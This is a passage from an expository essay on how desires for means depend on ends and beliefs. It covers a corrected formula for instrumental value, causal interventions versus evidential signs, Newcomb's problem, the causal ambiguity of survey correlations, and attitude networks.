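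One could avoid the error by giving every absence a value of 0, but this conflicts with the formula's own rule for working out the value of an outcome. A better repair is to define a single quantity, D(o), as the difference that o makes for the person:

D(o) = r(o) − r(not-o) + the sum, over each direct effect x of o, of D(x) × [P(x | do(o)) − P(x | do(not-o))]

P(x | do(o)) is the probability of x if something from outside brought o about. In the clinic example this equals the ordinary probability of x given o, though the two can differ. D is −100 for flu, −100 × (0.05 − 0.20) = 15 for the vaccination, 15 × 0.4 = 6 for the clinic, and 6 × 0.5 = 3 for the grant. The difference made by not having the vaccination is still −15, as it should be, but the new formula does not subtract it from 15.

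The sum must include only direct effects. The clinic also affects Miriam's risk of flu, but it does so through the vaccination. If we added 6 for the effect on vaccination and another 6 for the reduced risk of flu, we would be back at 12.

The repair doesn't affect de Font-Reaulx's main claim, which is that people's desires for means depend on their ends and beliefs. He offers the formula in an appendix, as a simple version of a proposal. But the error would matter to anyone who used the formula to compare a means close to an end with one several steps away, because it would exaggerate the importance of the more remote one.

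### When the contributions do not add up

The repaired formula still works only if we can calculate what each direct effect contributes and add up the results. It fails if the same effect can come about by two routes. Suppose the clinic's waiting room is full of people with flu, which adds 0.01 to Miriam's risk whether or not she gets vaccinated. Flu is now a direct effect of the clinic as well as an indirect one. Her overall risk is 0.105 with the clinic and 0.155 without it, so the clinic is worth 5. But the repaired formula gives 6 for the effect on vaccination plus 5 for the overall effect on flu, a total of 11. We get the right answer by counting only the extra 0.01 as the direct effect on flu, which gives 6 − 1 = 5.

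Effects can also overlap. Suppose Miriam's employer is considering a scheme that would provide both the vaccination and an air filter that halves whatever risk of flu remains. The vaccination alone would reduce her risk from 0.20 to 0.05 and be worth 15. The filter alone would reduce it from 0.20 to 0.10 and be worth 10. Together they would reduce it to 0.025, so the scheme is worth 17.5. Adding the two separate values would give 25, which is more than the 20 that eliminating the risk would be worth.

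In other cases the sum is too low. Someone who has neither a torch nor batteries gains nothing from getting only one, but may gain a lot from a parcel containing both. Ambuehl and colleagues note more generally that a total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effects only in linear models, where the effect of one cause does not depend on whether another is present.

The values of the ends may not be additive either. For the parents of a small child, both having flu at once may be much more than twice as bad as only one having it. A list that gives each parent's flu a separate value can't represent this.

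A more general definition avoids all these problems. Let R be how good or bad everything that happens is for the person's ultimate ends, taken together. Then

D(o) = the expected value of R given do(o) − the expected value of R given do(not-o),

where an expected value is an average weighted by probability. This gives 5 for the clinic with the crowded waiting room and 17.5 for the employer's scheme. However, it requires the person to consider every way in which things might turn out, whereas the simpler formula lets Miriam work out what the vaccination is worth once and then use the result for the clinic, the grant and anything else that affects her chance of having it. The simpler formula is exact when each thing affects her ends only through the next link, and each link works equally well however the previous one came about. In other cases it is an approximation.

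### Why a sign is not a means

The probabilities in the repaired formula are about interventions, which are changes made from outside. To see why, suppose the vaccine does nothing, but careful people are much more likely to have it. Careful people have a 0.02 risk of flu and careless people a 0.22 risk, vaccinated or not. Among vaccinated people, 85% are careful, so the group's average risk is (0.85 × 0.02) + (0.15 × 0.22) = 0.05. Among unvaccinated people, only 10% are careful, so the group's average risk is (0.10 × 0.02) + (0.90 × 0.22) = 0.20.

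If Miriam knows all this but is unsure how careful she is, and then finds an old record showing that she had the vaccine in the autumn, she can reasonably lower her estimate of her risk to 0.05. Because the figures are the same as before, ordinary conditional probabilities would still make the vaccination worth 15, even though it would not lower her risk of flu. If a nurse tossed a coin to decide who got the vaccine, it would no longer go mainly to careful people, and those who received it would be as likely to catch flu as those who did not. The two probabilities in the repaired formula are therefore equal, and the vaccination is worth nothing as a means.

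The notation do(o) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To calculate P(x | do(o)), one takes a diagram of what causes what, removes every arrow into o, fixes o as having occurred, and leaves the rest unchanged. In this example, the arrow from carefulness to vaccination is removed, so the fact that someone has had the vaccine is no longer a reason to think they are careful. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) give the principle behind this in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, which is that an event caused by an intervention is not evidence of the event's normal causes.

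De Font-Reaulx says his formula should use Pearl's notation, though he omits it from the simple version. He would also replace ordinary conditional probabilities with the probability that x would occur if o did, because a high probability of x given o does not imply that o causes x.

All these probabilities are the person's own, so even a useless vaccine is worth 15 to Miriam if she believes it works. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an example by the economist Ran Spiegler in which a person repeatedly loses and regains such a mistaken belief. A woman has a disease that produces a harmless symptom. She can take a supplement that hides the symptom but does nothing for the disease. She cares only about the disease, but wrongly thinks the symptom causes it.

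When she does not take the supplement, the symptom and the disease tend to occur together, so she concludes that getting rid of the symptom would help and starts taking the supplement. If she takes it all the time, she never has the symptom, so it no longer varies with the disease. She then concludes that the supplement is useless and takes it less often, and the correlation returns. In Spiegler's model she settles on taking the supplement some of the time, as long as it is cheap enough. The model assumes that she never questions her theory of the disease, even though she could compare how often she is ill with and without the supplement. But it describes one way a desire for a useless means could last, because her belief about the means depends partly on how often she uses it.

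### Whether people choose by causes

The formula might describe how people ought to evaluate means but not how they do, since people might simply favour whatever tends to go with good results. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that tested this possibility against the theory that people decide using their beliefs about causes and treat their own choices as interventions. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions in similar ways.

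The fourth experiment, which the review by Ambuehl and colleagues describes in more detail, compared two causal stories about an action, an outcome and a further factor. In one story, the action caused the factor, which caused the outcome. In the other, the factor caused both the action and the outcome. The two stories imply the same pattern of correlations, so nobody could tell them apart just by watching. In Miriam's case, the first story would be that the vaccination produces antibodies, which prevent flu, and the second would be that being careful leads people both to have the vaccination and to avoid flu.

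Hagmayer and Sloman asked participants how likely it was that the further factor was present. When someone had merely observed the action, participants gave the same answers for both stories. When someone had deliberately chosen the action, or something had forced it, participants thought the factor more likely in the story where the action caused it. This is what Pearl's method implies. Someone who chooses a working vaccine has reason to expect antibodies, but someone who chooses a useless vaccine that careful people favour can't infer from that choice that they are careful.

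These results are good evidence that people can distinguish causes from signs when making choices, but weaker evidence that they do so whenever they want something, because such studies typically tell participants the causal structure. Miriam has to work it out from news reports and her colleagues' experiences. Hagmayer and Meder studied a situation somewhat closer to hers, in which participants made a series of decisions and learned from the results. The participants' choices were highly consistent with their hypotheses about the causal structure, and they used what they had learned to judge how a change in the situation would affect their options. Their existing hypotheses also influenced how they interpreted the results.

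People can identify causes correctly and still misjudge probabilities. In *Causal reasoning in decision making*, Saito and Shimazaki (2010) tested Hagmayer and Sloman's theory using a structure in which one cause has two effects. Their first experiment varied the base rate, or how common something is to begin with. Participants' estimates after a choice resembled their estimates after an intervention, as the theory predicts, but did not reflect the differences in base rate. In the second experiment, which varied how strong the causes were, participants neglected the common cause. These results count against the view that people literally carry out the calculation. Someone who knows that the vaccination helps prevent flu, but ignores how common flu is, may want the vaccination about as much in a mild winter as in an epidemic.

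Ambuehl and colleagues find a similar pattern in research on causal reasoning more generally. People's estimates usually move in the right direction, but they tend to move less than they should. People also make mistakes about causal chains. In an experiment by Rehder (2014), participants heard about three things, the first of which caused the second, which caused the third. Even when they knew whether the second was present, they thought the third was more likely if the first was present. A person who reasoned like this about Miriam might think that the clinic still protected her from flu after she had been vaccinated, which would be another way of counting the clinic's benefit twice.

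This may not be a mistake if the participants have a richer theory than the experimenter gave them. In an experiment by Park and Sloman that Ambuehl and colleagues discuss, people considered several cases in which one cause had two effects, such as living in Africa leading to wearing sunglasses and long sleeves. Some versions gave both effects the same explanation, such as strong sunlight. Others gave them different explanations, such as that the sleeves protected against malaria. Across the cases, learning that one effect was absent lowered the average estimate of the chance of the other from 75.8 to 66.5 when the explanation was the same, but only from 75.1 to 72.0 when the explanations differed. People told that sunlight explained both the sunglasses and the sleeves may reasonably have taken bare arms as a sign that the sunlight was weak where that person lived.

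People may not think in probabilities either. Sloman and Lagnado (2015), in *Causality in Thought*, regard diagrams like Pearl's, with probabilities attached, as the best standard for causal reasoning but an incomplete account of how people do it. They argue that people also think about mechanisms, tell stories, and imagine how events would unfold. Miriam may picture herself in bed with a fever, think about how the vaccine would prevent this, and want the vaccine without multiplying anything. The strength of her desire could still change roughly as the formula predicts.

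### Reasons to want a sign

Some philosophers deny that only causes should count when people choose. According to evidential decision theory, a person should do whatever would be the best news about how things will turn out, so the theory uses the ordinary conditional probability P(x | o). Causal decision theory uses the probability that x would happen if she brought o about. De Font-Reaulx's simple formula can be read either way. He says that a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker can represent Miriam's case, and Jeffrey's theory is the standard version of evidential decision theory. He clearly sides with the causal reading only when he adds Pearl's notation.

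The two theories conflict most famously in Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Someone who takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Its defenders point out that people who follow this advice usually end up much richer. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the $1 million is already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 either way.

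When the vaccine does nothing and careful people favour it, evidential decision theory seems to imply that Miriam should have it, because having it would be good news about her risk. A common reply is that she can learn the same thing by noticing what she is like. If she already knows that she is careful, her risk is 0.02 whether or not she has the vaccine, so having it gives her no further evidence about it, and the two theories agree. This reply works when people know themselves well enough, but not in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee people's choices better than they can themselves.

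Dealy's defense of pursuing signs does not rely on evidential decision theory. He accepts a principle that causal decision theorists could also accept: a person has a reason, from her own point of view, to do something if she wants some state of affairs and believes that doing it is or might be a means to that state of affairs. She need not want the state of affairs for its own sake. If she wants it only as a sign of something else and can bring it about, she has a reason to do so, even if she knows that this will not help bring about what she really hopes for.

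In one of Dealy's examples, Patrick loves alligators and believes that an extraordinary predictor spared an alligator's life if and only if she predicted rain in Bangkok tomorrow. He therefore hopes for rain. Suppose he could make it rain by seeding the clouds, and that the predictor would have foreseen this. Seeding the clouds is a means to the rain, which he wants, so by Dealy's principle he has a reason to do it. But the predictor has already decided whether to spare the alligator, and nothing Patrick does now will affect that.

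One objection is that people who want signs really want knowledge. A text from Judy would cause Tom to learn whether she likes him, so his desire for the text would be an ordinary instrumental one. Dealy replies that Patrick hopes for rain but does not want to know about it. Dealy also imagines that hackers have encrypted Tom's messages so that nobody can ever read them. Tom can still hope that one of the messages says "Yes", although he cannot learn anything from it.

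Dealy also has to show that hopes like these are desires that play some part in a person's mind. He admits that some true statements about what people want do not describe such a desire. For example, it is true that he wants a new car and an even number of hairs on his head, but only because he wants the car and believes that the combination would be a means to having it or a sign of it. He never daydreams about the combination, and would not be disappointed to get the car and have an odd number of hairs. Patrick's hope for rain is different if he keeps thinking about the weather in Bangkok and would be unhappy to hear that it would be dry.

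The repaired formula gives Patrick's rain a value of zero, because bringing about the rain would not change the alligator's chances. If Dealy is right, the formula therefore measures only instrumental desires, not all the desires that people have because of other desires. Adding a second term for what o is evidence of would again make the sham vaccine worth something to Miriam when she is unsure how careful she is. Dealy argues that reasons based on wanting a sign are of an inferior kind, and that reasons based on intrinsic desires can override them.

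His argument also applies only when the sign would still be evidence if the person produced it herself, and usually it would not be. If Tom borrowed Judy's phone and sent himself a "Yes", the text would not be evidence of her feelings, and he would have no reason to want it. Similarly, if Miriam had the sham vaccine only to look careful, that would be poor evidence that she was. Patrick's rain is different only because the predictor would have taken his cloud-seeding into account.

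## Why correlations between attitudes fit more than one explanation

Miriam can tell a means from a sign if she knows enough about vaccines. A researcher who wants to know why people want things may have only the correlations from a survey. Suppose a survey measures how much people care about their health (A), how much they want to exercise (B) and how much they want a gym membership (C). The correlation is 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.3 between A and C. Quite different explanations lead to exactly these correlations. One natural explanation is that people want to exercise for the sake of their health, and want the membership for the sake of exercise.

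### Three explanations for one set of numbers

It helps to measure each attitude in standard deviations, a common unit for how far people are from the average. If people want exercise because they care about their health, and want the membership because they want exercise, we can write

B = 0.6A + other influences

C = 0.5B + other influences

We assume that the other influences, which might include free time and income, are unrelated to A and to each other. Someone who cares about health one standard deviation more than average will, on average, want exercise 0.6 standard deviations more than average and the membership 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations more. When the desires are measured in standard deviations, these figures are also the correlations, so the equations fit the survey.

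Now suppose the causation runs the other way. People want the membership because their friends belong to the gym. They then come to want exercise so that the fee is not wasted, and thinking about exercise makes them care about their health. Then B = 0.5C + other influences, and A = 0.6B + other influences. The correlation between A and C is again 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the other two correlations are also unchanged.

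Or perhaps people simply enjoy exercise. They want the membership because it gives them somewhere to exercise, and they care about their health because illness would stop them exercising. Then A = 0.6B and C = 0.5B, each plus other influences, and the three correlations are still 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. If all the influences follow a bell curve, the three explanations also imply the same values for every other statistic the survey could produce.

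The explanations predict different results if an outside influence changes one of the attitudes. The table gives the average effect of raising an attitude by one standard deviation.

| Explanation | Raise caring about health (A) | Raise wanting exercise (B) | Raise wanting membership (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health → exercise → membership | B rises 0.6, C rises 0.3 | C rises 0.5 | No other change |
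| Membership → exercise → health | No other change | A rises 0.6 | B rises 0.5, A rises 0.3 |
| Exercise → health and membership | No other change | A rises 0.6, C rises 0.5 | No other change |

For example, a frightening documentary about heart disease might make people care more about their health without directly affecting their other two attitudes. They would come to want exercise and gym memberships only if they wanted those things for the sake of their health. Otherwise, caring about health is an effect of the other attitudes, and changing an effect leaves its causes alone. A gym that paid for the documentary in the hope of new members would be wasting its money. (On the constitutive account, wanting the membership is not strictly an effect of wanting exercise, but the predictions about raising A are the same.)

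*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a general rule for when this problem arises. When there are no hidden variables, two diagrams are equivalent if they have the same links and the same "head-to-head" points, which are variables with arrows coming in from two others that have no link between them. The three gym diagrams, whose structures also appear in the paper's first example, all link A with B and B with C, and none has a head-to-head point. They are equivalent because the probability that two things are both true is P(A) × P(B | A), which equals P(B) × P(A | B), so we can describe a link between two variables equally well starting from either end.

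In a fourth diagram, caring about health (A) and wanting a membership (C) are independent of each other, and each makes people want exercise. A and C would then have no correlation. The observed 0.3 counts against this explanation, so the researcher can learn something about causes from the survey.

A hidden variable could also explain the correlations. Suppose that growing up in an active family makes people care about their health and want exercise, with effects of 0.8 and 0.75 respectively. These two attitudes would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, although neither affects the other. If wanting exercise then makes people want a membership, all three correlations match the survey again, but the documentary would sell no memberships. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) notes that some diagrams with hidden common causes are also impossible to tell apart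 by observing which variables depend on which. At least in linear models, the same is true of some diagrams with loops. Loops might be realistic here, since exercise and concern for health could reinforce each other.

Davidson raised a similar problem about the driver whose raised arm could have been a signal or a wave, but here we have a statistical pattern across many people.

### Explanation without correlation

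One attitude can also explain another when the two do not correlate. Suppose that half of a group of 400 people care about the climate and half do not. Within each half, 100 people believe that a carbon tax would help the climate, and 100 believe that it would harm it, perhaps by driving factories to countries with dirtier power stations. Nobody has any other reason to want or oppose the tax. If we score wanting the tax as +1, opposing it as −1 and indifference as 0, the 100 people who care and think the tax would help score +1, the 100 who care and think it would harm score −1, and the 200 who do not care score 0. The average is 0 in both halves, so caring about the climate does not correlate with wanting the tax, although it is part of why 100 people want the tax and another 100 oppose it.

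| | Believes the tax helps | Believes the tax harms |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the climate | Wants the tax (+1) | Opposes the tax (−1) |
| Does not care | Indifferent (0) | Indifferent (0) |

The average score is 0 both among people who care about the climate and among those who don't, so caring and wanting the tax are uncorrelated. Yet caring, together with a belief about the tax's effects, completely explains each person's attitude. Anyone who stops caring will become indifferent, and anyone who cares but changes her mind about the effects will change sides.

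This happens because the strength of an instrumental desire depends on how much someone wants the end, multiplied by the difference the means would make, as in the formula for Miriam's vaccination. When that difference is positive for some people and negative for others, the effects of the end cancel out. If 75% of each half believed that the tax would help, the correlation would be about 0.38. It would be 1 if everybody believed this, and −1 if everybody believed that the tax would do harm. Each person's attitude has the same explanation in all these cases, and the correlation changes only because different numbers of people hold each belief.

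A defender of correlational accounts could fairly say that this example relies on a crude statistic. If the researcher recorded only whether people wanted the tax, half of those who cared would say yes and none of the others would, a correlation of about 0.58. But a small change to the example removes this correlation. Suppose the people who do not care would instead welcome a warmer climate. Those of them who think the tax would limit warming now oppose it, and those who think it would increase warming want it. Exactly half of each camp wants the tax, so knowing only what a person hopes for the climate does not help predict whether she wants it. Knowing only what she believes about the tax does not help either, but someone who knows both can predict her attitude perfectly.

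The researcher would therefore need to ask about the relevant beliefs and look at how they combine with the ends. A theory of instrumental desire gives a reason to do this. Someone who started from a table of correlations between pairs of attitudes would see a row of zeros and probably investigate something else.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) divides questions about causes into three levels. The lowest is association, which is what seeing one thing indicates about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The next is intervention, as when a shop owner asks what will happen if she doubles a price. Past sales alone can't answer this, since earlier price rises may have happened under different market conditions. The highest is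 the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, given Joe's salary after two years of college, what would he be earning if he had finished?

We can ask all three kinds of question about the gym. The question about association is whether people who care about their health are more likely to want a membership. The question about intervention is whether more people would want one after a successful health campaign. The counterfactual question is whether Joan, who cares about her health and wants a membership, would still want it if she didn't care about her health. This is the closest of the three to asking whether she wants the membership because she cares about her health, although a second reason could have taken over if she didn't, as the bonus might have in Miriam's case.

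According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The three explanations for the survey show why an association isn't enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Similarly, the results of an intervention can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose that a health campaign reaches people chosen at random, and that 50% of them then want a membership, compared with 30% of everyone else. The campaign may have given the desire to 20% of the people it reached and had no effect on the rest, or it may have given the desire to 50% and discouraged the 30% who would otherwise have had it. Of the people who want a membership after the campaign, the proportion who want it because of the campaign could be anything from 40% to 100%. The experiment can't narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without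 the campaign.

These gaps also occur outside contrived examples. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

A survey taken once compares different people, but the claim that Joan wants a membership because she cares about her health is about Joan alone. Patterns across people need not hold within any of them. People who respond faster in psychological tests are often more accurate too, but when one person tries to respond faster, her accuracy falls. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives this as a standard example. Both patterns can occur because some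 people are better at the tests, which makes them both faster and more accurate, but each person still has to trade speed against accuracy.

Researchers call a relation ergodic when it is the same across people as within them. Height and weight are roughly ergodic, in an example from *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, since taller people tend to be heavier and a child who grows taller usually gets heavier too. Relations among attitudes and feelings are less reliably ergodic. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues on six samples, in which fear and avoidance always had a positive correlation across people. The correlation varied much more within individuals. One subgroup showed none, and a small proportion of people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

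In *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, Brandt and Morgan (2021) looked for the same problem in political attitudes. They used data on people in the Netherlands and the United States, collected over periods of six months to ten years. Most of the variation came from stable differences between people rather than changes within them. The correlations across people were larger than those within a person, and sometimes the two had opposite signs. Correlations from a single survey most resembled those across people. The Dutch sample was representative but the American one was not, so the results are less certain for Americans in general.

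Stable differences between people could easily produce the correlations in the gym example. People from active families may care more about health and want more exercise all their lives, even if a change in how much one of them cares about her health would not affect her desire to exercise. Grossmann raises the same issue about political opinions in *How we connect our political beliefs*. Americans who favour abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty, but it does not follow that someone who changed her mind about abortion would also change her mind about the death penalty.

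Following one person over time avoids this mistake but does not establish causes. Joan's New Year's resolutions might make her care more about her health and want a gym membership more every January, even if neither attitude affects the other. Comparisons between people can reveal causes when the researcher assigns treatments at random, but they then give only the average effect.

### What a utility function leaves out

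Economists and decision theorists often describe what someone wants with a utility function rather than with correlations. A utility function describes one person, so it avoids the problem of pooling different people's attitudes. But de Font-Reaulx points out that it can rank being vaccinated and being free of flu without showing that Miriam wants the first because of the second.

Suppose Miriam assigns 15 to having the vaccination and 100 to avoiding flu, as in the earlier calculation. Her colleague Omar assigns the same numbers, so their utility functions are identical on these two outcomes. But Omar thinks the vaccine is useless, and his 15 comes entirely from a bonus his employer will pay him for having it, which Miriam does not qualify for. If both learn for certain that the vaccine does not work, Miriam's 15 falls to 0 and Omar's does not change. If the employer cancels the bonus instead,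 Omar's falls to 0 and Miriam's does not change. We could not tell from the original numbers which of them would react to which piece of news.

A decision theorist can reply that we should list the outcomes in more detail. Whether or not Miriam gets flu, being vaccinated is worth the same to her as being unvaccinated. Omar is better off by 15 with the vaccination and its bonus in either case. If we add their beliefs about the vaccine, we can calculate how each will react to the news. This is a good reply, and de Font-Reaulx thinks that one version of decision theory can represent Miriam's case. He objects to using a utility function alone, without the person's beliefs. A computer program that learned people's values this way might treat Miriam's vaccination as evidence that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu.

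Utility functions leave out people's reasons for their preferences by design. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how economists in the 1930s tried to free their subject from the theory that people pursue only pleasure. When John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later reintroduced numerical utilities, they treated preferences between options as basic and constructed the numbers to reflect them, which doesn't require including the reasons behind those preferences.

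### Pollock's argument from economy

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, argues that preferences cannot be basic in human minds, because there would be too many of them to store. Suppose only 150 features of the world matter to someone, such as whether she has flu and whether her father is well. Each feature can be present or absent, which makes 300 simple facts. She can store a number for each fact and add these numbers to find the value of most combinations. Where adding gives the wrong value, she can store the exception. Pollock's example is a dish of vanilla ice cream, which is worth much less to someone who has to eat a dill pickle first. With the exceptions included, she might need roughly 300 numbers.

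If she instead stored a ranking, she would need a separate place in it for every combination that mattered, because she could not work out a combination's place from the places of its parts. For example, if she prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a coat, that does not determine whether she would give up the holiday for the bicycle and the coat together. Pollock puts the number of combinations at 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, and cites an estimate that human memory holds only about 10⁹ bits.

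His count includes impossible combinations, such as having flu and not having it. If we leave those out, each feature can be present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. That is still far too many to store, so the correction does not affect his conclusion. In the later book *Thinking about Acting*, he calls basing values on preferences "computationally impossible".

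Pollock's argument supports the idea that people work out many of their attitudes when they need them, from a much smaller stored set. Instrumental desires would shrink that set further, since Miriam would not have to store a value for every clinic and every grant that might affect her chance of a vaccination. But the argument does not show that people use instrumental desires to store less. Some of the 300 stored numbers could be for things that a person first wanted as means. The argument also depends on being able to add most values together. The combination of the torch and its batteries would need its own entry, and if such cases were very common, the list would become long too.

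Decision theorists can reply that preferences are what we can observe. Someone can tell that she would put her father's health before doing the laundry, but probably not how many times more she wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that all measurement must rest on some immediate sensation. They thought that for utility this was the sensation of preferring one thing to another. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences include enough wagers and are sufficiently consistent, those preferences determine how much she wants each thing.

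Pollock accepts that people can introspect their preferences but not numerical values. He also accepts the proofs, but says they do not show how anyone's mind works. This seems right, because preferences could be the best evidence we have about a person's desires even if her brain computes the preferences from the desires.

The evidence is also less solid than the reply suggests. In an experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose between two bets, each worth about $4 on average but with different possible wins and losses. When asked to bid for each bet, they were often willing to pay more for the one they had not chosen. If people's preferences depend on whether they are choosing or bidding, neither task simply reveals a preference they already had. Pollock's view has a similar difficulty, since there may be no stable fact about how much a person wants each bet.

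### What more data and more assumptions can do

The gym survey contained only three correlations, and researchers can often collect more data. The strongest objection to the gym argument is that enough correlational data, combined with information about timing and reasonable assumptions about causal structure, can identify causes.

An extra survey question can sometimes separate explanations that the original survey could not, without the researcher having to change anyone's attitudes. Suppose the researcher also asks whether people have a parent with heart disease, and finds that this has a correlation of 0.4 with caring about health. If people want exercise for the sake of their health, and a gym membership for the sake of exercise, having a parent with heart disease should also have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with wanting exercise and 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 with wanting a membership.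 If caring about health is only an effect of the other attitudes, or of growing up in an active family, both correlations should be zero.

This works only if a parent's illness affects the desire for exercise solely through concern for health, and if nothing else connects them. But a doctor might have told the whole family to exercise, or families who seldom exercise might have more heart disease and also raise children who dislike sport. The six correlations now in the survey can't rule out all such possibilities, so the researcher needs evidence about families and doctors from another source.

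Pearl describes a more general method for dealing with common causes. If an active upbringing is the only thing that affects both caring about health and wanting exercise, the researcher can compare people who had the same kind of upbringing and then average the results over the whole population:

P(B | do(A)) = the sum, over each kind of upbringing z, of P(B | A, z) × P(z)

Suppose that half the population had an active upbringing, and that 90% of them care about their health, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that, whether or not they care about their health, 80% of those with an active upbringing want to exercise, compared with 20% of the others. Then 74% of the people who care about their health want to exercise, compared with 26% of those who do not. But the formula gives (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 50% in both cases, so caring about health has no effect on wanting to exercise.

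The answer is correct if the assumption about upbringing is correct. Pearl emphasises that in a case like this, nothing in the data could confirm or refute the assumption. His claim that researchers cannot learn the effects of interventions from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data", is about observation without such assumptions. A researcher who uses the formula has already decided which things could explain which, and a purely correlational account does not include that information.

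Other methods search for the structure itself. Verma and Pearl describe an algorithm that starts from the correlations and recovers the links and some of the arrows, including those at head-to-head points, but it cannot distinguish between equivalent diagrams. Such methods usually rely on the two assumptions stated in *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (2021). The causal Markov assumption is that once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its effects tells us more about it. The faithfulness assumption is that variables are independent only when the causal structure requires them to be.

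The second version of the carbon tax example violates faithfulness, because what people hope for the climate affects whether they want the tax, yet the two are statistically independent. Verma and Pearl acknowledge that such coincidences are always possible, and cite a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that they have probability zero under reasonable assumptions. An exact balance of opinion about the carbon tax would be such a coincidence, but a researcher with a sample of a few hundred people could not distinguish it from a near balance, and near balances are not so unlikely when the public is divided over whether a policy works.

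Timing helps identify causes because causes come before their effects, but an attitude can also respond to something that has not happened yet. *Using person-specific networks in psychotherapy* (von Klipstein, Riese and colleagues, 2020) considers a socially anxious person whose anxiety rises before she meets people. Her anxiety predicts the meetings, but she is anxious because she expects them. Similarly, someone who has decided to join a gym next month might start talking about her health now, and a researcher who recorded only the dates would get the explanation backwards.

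The interval between measurements matters too. Von Klipstein and colleagues suggest that exercise might make an unfit person feel worse over the next few hours but better over the following weeks. They also describe a study by Bastiaansen and colleagues in which several research teams analysed the same series of measurements from one patient. The teams' recommendations about what to treat varied widely, even though they all knew the order in which everything had happened.

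## Attitude networks and what they predict about change

Attitudes that people tend to hold together need not change together. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), an essay on American political opinion, introduced the usual terms for this difference. Two attitudes show static constraint if knowing that a person has one helps to predict whether she has the other. They show dynamic constraint if changing one would lead her to change the other. In Converse's example of static constraint, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive taxes and federal aid to education. Her attitudes to Social Security and taxes would also show dynamic constraint if coming to support the expansion would lead her to change her mind about taxes.

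An instrumental desire involves dynamic constraint in one direction, in that a change in the desire for the end changes the desire for the means. Converse's definition of dynamic constraint does not specify a direction, or what makes one attitude change when another does.

### Why attitudes come in packages

Converse thought that logic explains little of the constraint between political attitudes. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, yet American adults who favoured more welfare services tended to want tax cuts the most. Logic has an effect only when people think about the ideas together. Converse describes an experiment in which William McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students. McGuire never pointed out the connections, but the students' answers were more consistent when they took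 the questionnaire again a week later.

According to Converse, most constraint is social. People in similar positions have similar interests and information, so they tend to share several attitudes. He compares this with a correlation produced by a common cause. Political thinkers also combine ideas into packages that other people adopt. The Shakers, an American religious sect, believed in plain dress, celibacy and communal property. Someone who knew the Amish might have expected the Shakers to reject technology too, but the Shakers prized labour-saving devices and invented an early washing machine.

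People who adopt a package of views may learn which views go together without learning why. Converse expected that most Americans of his time had picked up the idea that communists were atheists, but that no more than about a quarter would try to explain the connection. The same could be true of policies and ends. One voter may favour a carbon tax because she thinks it would reduce emissions, while another may favour it knowing only that people who worry about the climate do. Both contribute to the correlation between climate concern and support for the tax, but only the first has a means-end belief.

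### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed one of the best-known theories of how people's priorities vary together. It has ten broad motivational goals, which he calls "values". *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) lists them as self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The standard questionnaire presents short portraits of people and asks respondents how much they resemble each one.

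Researchers can then arrange the values on a circle, with those that people tend to rank high together close to each other. Stimulation is next to self-direction, for example, while power is opposite universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare. According to Schwartz, this is because neighbouring values share motivations and opposite values have competing goals. A researcher who knows that somebody cares unusually strongly about power can use the circle to predict several of that person's other priorities.

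Some negative correlations between values result from how researchers score priorities. They often subtract each person's average rating from each of her ratings, to measure how much each value matters to her relative to the others. Her adjusted scores then add up to zero. With ten values whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between two values has to be −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever people's priorities are. A slightly negative correlation is therefore poor evidence that two values conflict, though a strongly negative one between opposite values is more informative.

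The circle also cannot represent one value as a means to another, because the distance from power to security is the same as the distance from security to power. One person might want power because it would make him safe, and another might want a secure job because it would help him gain power. If both rated the two values equally highly, their scores would be the same.

### From a survey to a network

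An attitude network shows how a set of attitudes vary together. Each attitude is a node, and the links between nodes, called edges, usually represent partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how two attitudes vary together after controlling for all the others in the survey.

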